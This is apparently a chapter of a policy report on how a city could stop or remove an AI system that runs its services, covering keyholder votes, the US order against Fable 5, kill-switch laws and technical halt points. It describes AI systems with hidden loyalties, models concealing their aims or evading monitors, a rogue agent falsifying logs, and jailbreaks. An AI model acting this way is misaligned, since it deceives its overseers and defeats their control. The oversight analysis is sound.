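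Ash's obedience to its real owner was useful in another test. Ash had published a researcher's name without permission, and the researcher used its apology to demand one concession after another, until Ash agreed to leave the server. Ash spent more than an hour promising to go. Then Chris, its owner, wrote that it should stay, and it complied at once. A city would want its AI to respond this quickly to a genuine override, so it is even more important that nobody can fake one.

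An adversary can also change the rules about who gives orders. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the server and to store a link to it. He later edited the document to add a list of banned members, and when he asked Ash to enforce the bans, it removed people from the server. If a contractor could edit the list of keyholders that the city's AI consulted, he could add himself to it.

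Digital signatures avoid most of these problems. Each keyholder gets a small device containing a private key, which is a secret number, and the city publishes a matching public key. The device uses the private key and the text of the order to calculate a signature. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but nobody can produce it without the private key, and changing a single word of the order makes the signature invalid. The order also needs a date and a serial number, or somebody could resend last year's suspension order. The bank and the pumping stations should check the signatures themselves instead of asking the AI whether an order is valid.

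ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, protects the master key of that system in a similar way. At least three of seven trusted volunteers have to attend a ceremony in a secure building before the staff can use the key. In February 2020 ICANN postponed a ceremony because the lock on a safe had failed. The city should therefore keep spare devices in several places and test them.

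A signature proves which device signed the order, but not that its owner was sober, honest or free from threats. A kidnapper can force one keyholder to sign, but would need to force five to remove the AI. Unlike missile officers, the keyholders also have to judge whether an order is right, so they need the auditors' evidence as well as their signing devices.

### Removing an AI to install another

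Keyholders also have to guard against people who want to replace the AI with one of their own. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state. It assumes AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy and hacking. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials who might disobey with AI systems loyal only to those leaders, or use powerful AI that nobody else had access to. They could also build hidden loyalties into public systems.

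Forethought describes how a hidden loyalty could spread. The head of an AI company replaces his researchers with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation builds the same loyalty into its successors, until some of them run military equipment. No one else needs to know about the plan. The scenario is speculative, but experiments support one step, since researchers have already trained models to hide their aims until they get a chance to act on them.

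Forethought writes mainly about companies, heads of state and armies, but a mayor with a secretly loyal AI could try something similar in the city. He would want removal to be easy until his AI is in office and hard afterwards. He could stage a grave event, remove the current AI with the help of two friendly keyholders, and offer his own as an emergency replacement. The same two keyholders would then vote against every attempt to remove his AI.

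The city can make this much less attractive by separating removal from replacement. Five votes would remove the AI and return its work to the human departments. Appointing another AI would take seven votes, cast after an audit by people who had no part in the removal. If the mayor controls only two keyholders, an unjustified appointment has about a 0.02% chance of getting through, assuming the other seven are as hard to fool as before. A seven-vote rule will also block some good appointments, but in those cases the city just stays under human rule. This protection depends on having people who can do the work, because a city without dispatchers may have to accept whatever replacement the mayor offers.

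Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and that AI companies protect their models even against their own senior executives. It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many such safeguards on the way to seizing power. In the city, a council majority could amend the ordinance to lower the threshold. The council could slow this down by delaying any change to the keyholders' powers until after the next election. The best time to adopt such a rule is before anyone knows whose AI will be in office, because every party then has to fear that it will be an opponent's.

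### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States government used almost none of these safeguards when it took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026. The models did not govern anyone, but the case is the best-documented example of a state ordering a leading AI system out of use.

On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests, such as those for help with hacking. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that the government had not objected.

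On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, called government officials. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter himself (Nolan 2026, in Fortune). At least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the public model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both versions, citing a national security threat it did not describe.

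The Commerce Department's written order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from accessing the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

The two sides described the evidence very differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Katie Moussouris,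 who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask.

Anthropic then repeated the work with other models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Fable had also written code to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic has a stake in these results, but it also tested other companies' models, so outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. If the results are right, withdrawing Fable did little to limit what an attacker could do.

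The government restored access to the models in stages. On 26 June it approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Fable 5 had stronger safeguards but stayed off-limits, because the government first restored access only for trusted defenders (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). Anthropic's new classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refused more harmless programming requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

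#### Authority

The government had no law written for stopping an AI model, so it used an export law. Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after Bloomberg had published the order, raises more doubts. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from listed countries, including Russia and China, but its order also barred the citizens of every ally. It is also unclear whether answering a question over the internet exports anything, since the user never receives the model.

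Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thinks there was no jailbreak, only the request to "fix this code". He still argues that the government needs the power to take such a model offline, that it deserves some deference in an emergency, and that Anthropic should have withdrawn Fable. His position is reasonable, because officials who hear on a Thursday night about a possible cyber weapon cannot wait for a full inquiry. By the standards proposed for the city, one credible alarm can justify a short suspension, but several people must agree to it and it must have a time limit. In Washington, one branch of government decided alone, and the published accounts of the order mention no expiry date.

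#### Reasons

The letter did not describe the danger, and the public kept hearing new reasons for the controls. Nolan lists fears of unauthorised Chinese access alongside the jailbreak. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials also complained that the company had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity. But Perez points out that the order expressly states that it does not authorise any requirement to get permission before releasing a model. Fortune (2026) reported that when the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

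A company can fix a jailbreak, but it can't easily prove that it is now serious enough. Unclear reasons for an order also invite suspicion. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes speculation that the government had singled it out. An official told Axios that no other model reached the same level of danger. Commerce could have supported this claim by publishing what the threat was and what Anthropic had to do about it, as Just Security recommended.

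Some secrecy was legitimate, because a full description of a jailbreak tells attackers how to use it. Publishing a flaw in the city's pump controls would carry the same risk. The city's keyholders should see all the evidence before they vote. Within a few days, the public should learn the grounds for the order and the conditions for ending it, but not the technical details.

#### Review

Nobody outside the dispute had to confirm the order or decide when it should end. Testers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But the centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. Legion Legaltech, a customer that had lost access, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, long before a court would normally decide such a case.

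Courts may be a weak check even when they have time. In an earlier lecture, *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Rozenshtein argues that American presidents can act in emergencies before Congress reacts, classify the details, and rely on judges to defer to them. More than forty national emergencies were in effect in the United States at the time. He suggests that emergency declarations could lapse after 30 or 60 days unless Congress renews them, though he doubts that a president would sign such a law. A council can more easily bind itself before the AI takes office. It could send every suspension order to a judge who is not a keyholder, and the order would lapse unless the judge confirmed the grounds within fourteen days.

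Even a careful procedure in the city would not have prevented the shutdown in June. If the city's AI had run on Fable 5, it would have stopped on a Friday evening without a single keyholder voting. The supplier and the national government each had the power to stop the model, and neither had to make sure that someone would answer the emergency calls. Lawmakers now want to create explicit shutdown powers, but Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it remains dangerously unclear who would use them and when. The city could run a model on its own computers, which would protect it from a mistaken order but also make it harder for anyone outside to stop a dangerous AI. If it depends on a supplier, it should at least require notice of a shutdown in the contract and keep enough dispatchers on call to take over within an hour.

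## What current law allows, and what has stopped harmful systems

A contract binds only the city and its supplier. National law determines whether anyone else may or must stop the city's AI, but most rules written for AI do not settle this. Perez surveyed forty such rules, including statutes, international principles, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and only three of those apply to an AI system that is already running: the European Union's AI Act, Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

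The other four are narrower. Two Chinese measures let regulators suspend an AI service, for instance when its provider refuses to correct a violation. Korea's newer AI act lets a minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation. Under California's AI Transparency Act, a company must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. An AI could meet this labelling requirement and still overdose the water with chlorine.

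Governments can do somewhat more than the survey suggests, because it excludes laws on older activities, such as driving, that now involve AI. In 2023 California's motor vehicle department suspended the permits of Cruise, a driverless taxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. A water regulator may have a similar power over a city's pumps, whatever software runs them.

### The three laws that reach a running system

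The EU AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes emergency dispatch and the safety components of water supplies, so two of the city's three functions would probably count. The list does not include the third, moving money between departments.

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to build in a "stop" button or something similar that halts the system "in a safe state". The people who may press it work for the deployer, the organisation using the system (here, the city). The Act does not define a safe state or list the circumstances that justify pressing the button, and no public authority may order anyone to press it.

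Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to consider that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the national regulator. The threshold is low, and an unexplained four-minute delay for ambulances in one district would probably meet it. But the city has to judge its own system, and if the AI is secretly loyal to the mayor, the mayor's staff may decide whether there is reason for concern. Perez adds that the provider writes the instructions and that deployers usually cannot inspect the model.

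A national regulator can order the responsible company or city to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system, and a recall can include disabling one already in use. The regulator may allow up to fifteen working days to comply, and takes its own measures only if the response is inadequate. That deadline is reasonable when software miscalculates fines, but it is too slow to prevent harm from a toxic dose of chlorine.

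Article 93 lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model, which can run many different products, to restrict, withdraw or recall it where necessary and appropriate. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawing a model could take it away from every city that relies on it, including those where it works well, much as the American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did.

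The Act can also move the duty to build a stop button to someone who cannot build one. If the city puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it, the city replaces the original developer as the provider. The developer must still give the city information and reasonable technical access, but mainly to help the system pass its legal assessment.

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but a later regulation revised the schedule for several of them (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). A European city buying an AI system to govern it now should therefore require a stop button in the contract instead of relying on the Act.

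Korea's law gives the power to more people. Under Article 60, the head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown when necessary to prevent imminent harm to someone's life or body. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could lawfully request the shutdown of a system that doesn't have one. No agency is in charge of the process, and Perez doubts that it would work in a real emergency. Article 60 also doesn't cover purely financial harm, so an agency couldn't use it to stop an AI that was emptying the city's bank account.

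Vietnam's AI law has been in force since March 2026, and Perez thinks it divides responsibilities more completely than any other national law he examined. Under Article 12, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities. State agencies can also require a suspension or recall when necessary, without waiting to see whether the company acts.

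Article 12 is weak because it can be used only after a serious incident. Vietnam's authorities have a broader power over systems that were already running when the law took effect, which they may suspend if they find a risk of serious harm. But that power lasts only for a transition period of twelve months, or eighteen in healthcare, education and finance. The temporary power is more useful against a hostile AI that is still behaving well.

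| Provision | Who may or must act | Trigger | Would the eastern delay be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 14 | The city's assigned overseers | None stated | Yes, if they choose to act |
| EU, Article 26(5) | The city | Reason to consider that there is a risk | Probably |
| EU, Article 93 | The European Commission | Necessary and appropriate | Only if the general model was at fault |
| Korea, Article 60 | The head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Arguably |
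| Vietnam, Article 12 | The developer and provider, or a state agency | A serious incident | Probably only after a death or grave injury |

### The AI Kill Switch Act and its rivals

The United States has no comparable law. California and New York require developers to report certain serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority within 24 hours. Neither state's law gives the authority power to stop the model. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. It also contains nothing about halting a system.

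Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to fill this gap on 23 July 2026. U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down completely. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

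The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that one of four things had happened:

- Someone or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something its developer or operator had not intended, and this killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- The system hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
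- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

This list is better than a bare reference to danger because three of its four entries require neither deaths nor economic damage, so the secretary could act before a disaster. The bill also has some good rules for carrying out an order. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check the company's compliance by audit or inspection and report to Congress. A company that defied an order could pay up to $20 million a day.

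The decision has few safeguards. The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but does not need their agreement. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the request goes to the same secretary and is treated as refused if the secretary does not answer within five days. The order stays in force meanwhile. A federal appeals court can review the order later. The order has no expiry date, though Perez recommends that such orders lapse after a short period unless the government shows again that they are necessary. The president can dismiss the secretary, who is therefore unlikely to stop an AI that secretly serves the president.

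The bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes structured testing and applies to systems offered to third parties, while the attack on Hugging Face began in an OpenAI test and involved an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents reached the open internet, but a company losing millions of dollars a day would dispute that.

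The bill would help the city only indirectly. The city's supplier might be large enough to fall under it, but a cheap model with the passwords to the pumps would not. When writing the rules, the department would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether users could switch to a backup, but an emergency order would only have to be proportionate to the incident.

One supporter of the bill, quoted in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, also argues that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers in higher-stakes markets. This is plausible for a customer like the city, which has more reason to trust a system it can stop. But if customer demand were enough, suppliers would already be competing on their shutdown functions, and the bill would be less urgent.

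At the end of November 2026 the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected as their caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

In September, the Senate's own proposals included John Kennedy's AI kill switch bill, a proposal by Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, and a safety bill from Josh Hawley, none of which had a date for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Kennedy, a Republican, then tried to pass his bill quickly, but fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked the attempt (Mark, 2026, *AI kill switch bill is dead*). Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, had already judged the chance of legislation before the midterm elections to be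 essentially gone.

Other House bills would require reports and audits rather than a way to stop an AI. In June, Moran had proposed a duty to report AI safety incidents (Nextgov/FCW, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, covers oversight of the most advanced models. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing their own requirements for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan's office outlined a version that would let states keep more protective laws, but its text had not appeared by the end of the month. Lieu says he would reject a bill that prevented states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones.

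The Democrats won both chambers in November, which makes some AI law more likely in 2027. But Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, as Giella (2026) recalls in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. Kennedy's and Moran's support suggests that a kill switch is one of the few measures the parties might agree on.

### California's change of mind

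California came close to requiring a kill switch two years earlier. S.B. 1047 would have required developers of very large models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training, the model and every modified version under the developer's control. Developers would have had to state in advance when they would carry one out and to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. Some operators of computing clusters would also have needed a shutdown capability.

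Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also argued that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. This second objection is strong in the city's case, where the passwords matter more than the training budget. It also applies to the federal bill, which uses a similar cost threshold. But it supports extending the duty to smaller systems in dangerous jobs rather than exempting the large ones.

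California Governor Newsom now supports a kill switch for AI. On 18 September 2026, he signed an executive order to speed up AI oversight, pursue independent safety audits and advance an emergency kill switch (Cirrone, *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order*, 2026). Five days later, his office named the experts who would help carry it out (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). On 18 November, he released wide-ranging recommendations that included a kill switch for dangerous releases by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic (LAist, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026).

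None of this yet gives California the power to stop an AI. A governor's order can direct state agencies, but a new duty on private companies generally needs a statute, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. The two AI safety bills he signed in 2026 cover independent assessment of new models and a register of auditors. Neither requires a kill switch, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. If a future law covers only the release of new models, it will do little to help a city that an AI already governs.

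### Britain's reasons for holding back

As of July 2026, Britain had no binding AI statute, and so no statutory kill switch for AI. In a 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government argued that rigid new requirements could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond to changes in the technology, and that existing regulators were best placed to apply general principles in their own industries. These were reasons for not legislating on AI in general, but they would also count against a statutory kill switch. The Labour government that took office in 2024 promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but had not enacted them by July 2026.

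Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can already make temporary regulations in an emergency that threatens serious harm, and they could probably use this power to order a company to disconnect an AI system. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them, and they lapse after thirty days. These limits are better than those in the American bill.

The white paper argues persuasively against detailed rules on how to build AI, because they would soon be out of date, but its argument is weaker against a power to stop AI. A government would rarely use that power, so companies would have little to do beyond building and testing a cutoff. Existing regulators can act only within their own industries, while a single AI system could run a city's budget, water and ambulances. Emergency regulations also cannot create a cutoff on the day it is needed.

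Britain has a better reason for doubt, because many of the models its public bodies use may run abroad. A British order could not switch off a model in an American data centre, but it could make a British city disconnect from the model, which would be enough to end the model's power over the city's residents.

### What has stopped harmful systems so far

Laws are only a rough guide to what happens when an AI system does harm, so Perez also studied the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. He took its 1,480 entries as of May 2026, set aside 80 to develop his method, and had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently. After he removed cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained. For each one, the models recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been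 possible. Perez settled their disagreements himself or by fixed rules. Where no rule decided a case, he chose the answer less favourable to his argument.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 cases, or 80%. The other 241 ended as follows.

| What stopped the system | Cases | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
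| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cutoff built into the system | 32 | 13% |

In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release because it was posting racist messages. In 2022 a court in Brazil halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. The most drastic agency order came in March 2019, when the American aviation regulator grounded every Boeing 737 MAX in the country three days after a second fatal crash involving the aircraft's flight-control software. Regulators in China and Europe had acted sooner. The American order is a good precedent for suspending an AI governor on incomplete evidence, because it came before investigators had established the cause of the crash.

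Perez found no case in which stopping the system would have been impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, somebody had the means and authority to stop the system but did not use them. In the other 632, either legal authority (506 cases) or the necessary technology (126) was missing. Where legal authority was missing, the operator could often have switched the system off, but nobody had the legal power to make the operator do so.

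The balance is very different for systems that act by themselves over several steps, where technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases (86%). The sample is small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the result, since the 95% confidence interval is about 71% to 94%. The result is weaker evidence about software than about machines, because 15 of the 30 cases involved vehicles and 8 involved robots, while only 6 involved software agents like the one that runs the city.

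Autonomous systems were also stopped more often, in 32% of incidents compared with 18% for systems with no autonomy. People may be quicker to act against a car than a biased score, or autonomous systems may do more obvious harm. Perez's data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### How far to trust the incident figures

The database contains only reported cases, and people are more likely to report a harm than a stop that prevented one, so the 80% figure probably overstates how rarely people stop AI systems in general. The figure also depends on a fine distinction about what counts as a stop. Perez counts it as a stop when Uber suspended its driverless tests after a car killed a pedestrian in 2018. He does not count a shopping mall's decision to take its security robots off patrol days after one ran into a child, because the harm was already complete.

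The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80% of cases, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Much of the disagreement concerned operators who could have shut down their own systems but had no legal duty to. These cases could be read as ones where a stop was available or as ones where the authority to compel it was missing. Agreement did not guarantee accuracy. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the answers in five.

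The finding that law was missing more often than technology depends heavily on how deepfakes are classified. Perez's rules class harm from AI-generated content on platforms as a legal gap, because nobody had a duty to remove it. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If those cases are excluded, legal authority was still missing in 67% of the rest. But if they are counted as technical, because no reliable filter for such content exists, the legal share falls to 41% and the conclusion reverses. Perez tests a smaller change, which affects only the 78 cases where the models disagreed and the rule settled the answer, and gets a legal share of 68% to 77%.

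The study is even less informative about AI that resists being stopped. It contains two such incidents. In 2022 a Cruise taxi drove away from a police officer, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept returning to a political topic after its operators' first corrections. Neither is good evidence of an AI trying to stay in power. The study's records also end before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

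### Robodebt and COMPAS

Two public systems show why legal authority matters even when the technology is easy to stop. Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated people's income by spreading a year's earnings evenly over 26 fortnights. A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earn nothing and claim benefits for the other half. The system would record A$500 for every fortnight and flag the student for hiding income while on benefits.

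Government lawyers warned in 2014, before Australia's Robodebt scheme began, that the law did not allow debts to be calculated from averaged income alone. From 2017 tribunal members cancelled individual debts for the same reason. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish these decisions, so the government kept sending notices to everyone else. Officials could have switched off the calculation at any time, but they stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, shortly before the Federal Court set aside the debt of one woman, Deanna Amato. By then the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

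COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and American judges have used its scores in bail and sentencing decisions. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had received a higher-risk score, compared with 23% of white defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova later showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that when the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ, a program generally cannot meet the developer's standard and also have equal error rates for both groups. No institution was responsible for choosing between the two standards, although someone had to.

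Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, argued that he could not properly challenge his COMPAS score because its formula was a trade secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court let judges keep using COMPAS, provided that the score did not determine the sentence and came with a written warning about its limits. Perez counts COMPAS among the systems that nobody stopped because no institution had the authority to review, suspend or withdraw them.

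Robodebt was easier to challenge than COMPAS because the computer's calculation decided what a person owed. Once a court had found one debt unlawful, the government could hardly defend the same calculation for everyone else. COMPAS only advised a judge, who could always say that other facts had determined the sentence. Having a person make the final decision can therefore protect a faulty system from the courts, even if that person nearly always follows the system's advice.

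### What a public body should write into its own rules

A council can fill the legal gap more easily than most victims of harmful AI, because it writes the ordinance that gives its AI power. The keyholders should also be able to suspend software that only advises, if officials rarely depart from its recommendations.

Individual appeals need a way to affect the whole system. The EU AI Act lets people complain to a regulator, but the regulator only has to take the complaint into account. Robodebt survived years of successful appeals because each one cancelled only a single debt. The city could publish every ruling that overturns an AI decision, and require the keyholders to vote on suspending the AI after ten reversals for the same reason. The number ten is arbitrary, but a fixed threshold would prevent officials from treating the hundredth case as an isolated error.

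Each order to stop an AI system should give reasons specific to that system. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, an American court blocked a six-month halt to deepwater drilling because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government withdrew the halt and issued another with the same effect, but a city that loses its first case may have to leave a dangerous AI running until it can issue a new order.

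If the council wants a subverted model destroyed, it also needs a way to verify the destruction. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo company, to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. The order relied on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them, but a copy of a model is easy to hide. Contracts should therefore give independent inspectors access to the supplier's storage and backups.

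The technical gap is harder to fill. Robodebt sent letters, and officials could stop it without anyone losing water or ambulance service. The city's AI acts continuously through pumps, payments and vehicles, so the council has to build and test a way to stop the AI before it starts governing.

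## Making the order take effect on a running system

Suppose five keyholders have signed an order to remove the city's AI. The AI keeps running until somebody disconnects it, locks it out or switches it off, and some of the equipment it uses belongs to other people. The city rents the model from a supplier, which runs it in a distant data centre. A program on a server at city hall connects the model to the bank, the pumps and the emergency vehicles.

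The model only produces text, such as a request to pay an invoice. An ordinary program reads the request and logs in to the bank to carry it out. Perez points out that people can therefore use ordinary means, such as cancelling a password, to stop the system from acting, whatever the model writes.

### Six places to halt the system

Perez identifies six places where people can halt such a system, and a halt at any one of them leaves something running.

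The supplier controls the model and can stop it from producing output for the city, for instance by blocking the city's account. The program then gets no new instructions, but it may still carry out the ones it has. If the model has just written a dosing schedule for the night, the chlorine pumps will follow it until morning.

The city controls the program's links to tools and services. Cutting one of these links is usually the most precise way to act, because the city can cancel the bank password and leave dispatch alone. But the program may try again or find another route. If it can no longer pay a contractor itself, for example, it might forward the invoice to a department that can.

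Here the city owns the server that runs the program, though many organisations rent one from a cloud company. Shutting down the server stops the program until a person or recovery software starts it again elsewhere. Many cloud services restart a failed program automatically. The model remains available to everyone else who uses it.

The supplier also controls the servers that run the model. Turning them off affects every customer who depends on them, but it leaves the city's program running and doesn't stop the requests that program has already sent to the bank and the pumps. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that the strongest AI systems run across multiple computers, so nobody can stop them by unplugging just one.

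A chip maker or regulator could control the chips in those servers only if the chips have a built-in means of control. Export rules govern who may buy a chip and don't affect one that is already running.

Finally, the utility and the data centre's operator control the power supply. Cutting it stops the machines in one building if no backup takes over, but it may corrupt the records that investigators will want.

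None of these halts reverses a payment or recalls a message. The attack on Hugging Face also revealed a place missing from Perez's list. The OpenAI agents had communicated through a shared store of software components that they were only supposed to read. Closing that store would have made it harder for the agents to work together, though they would all have kept running.

### Matching the halt to the incident

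At each of these places, people can act narrowly or broadly, blocking one internet address or thousands, or disconnecting one chip or a whole data centre. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that broader measures may do more collateral damage. It recommends that officials find the source of an incident, choose the least disruptive measure that will end it, contact whoever controls that measure, and check that it worked. Restricting access may be enough to stop a criminal from misusing a commercial model, but stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad measures at once.

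If a thief has stolen one payment password, the city can cancel just that one, but if a contractor has taken a bribe and nobody can trace the contractor's access, the city has reason to cancel every payment password and halt the program.

This advice is sensible, but it depends on people understanding the incident, and in the first hour they often don't. A halt that is too narrow also alerts an intruder or a hostile AI while leaving it other ways to act.

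Software can stop an agent long before nine keyholders can be reached by phone, and Axios reports that OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". The city could safely let software freeze payments, since a false alarm would only delay some invoices, but it should not let software shut down ambulance dispatch, because a false alarm could leave nobody sending ambulances.

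### Cutting the power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026), a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, lists six escalating responses to an AI that has escaped its operators' control: detection, voluntary disconnection, shutting down the model, shutting down the building, forcing network companies to cut the connection, and cutting the electricity. The paper puts cutting the electricity last, although many people would think of it first, because it is the least precise and costliest response.

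The paper argues that a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. In its example, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates accounts that nobody has listed and sends the firm false logs. The original developer has no control over the adapted agent or the machines. Nobody can shut down the software, but someone could cut the power to the building where it runs.

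Even then, Colgan and colleagues conclude, American officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough. They identify five ways an order could fail, including trouble locating the hardware, on-site backup power, and uncertainty about the law and the institutions that would have to act. The hardware is hard to locate because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible. If the companies involved refuse to help, officials would realistically have to go through the courts, and Colgan and colleagues consider disconnection from the grid a weak backstop at best.

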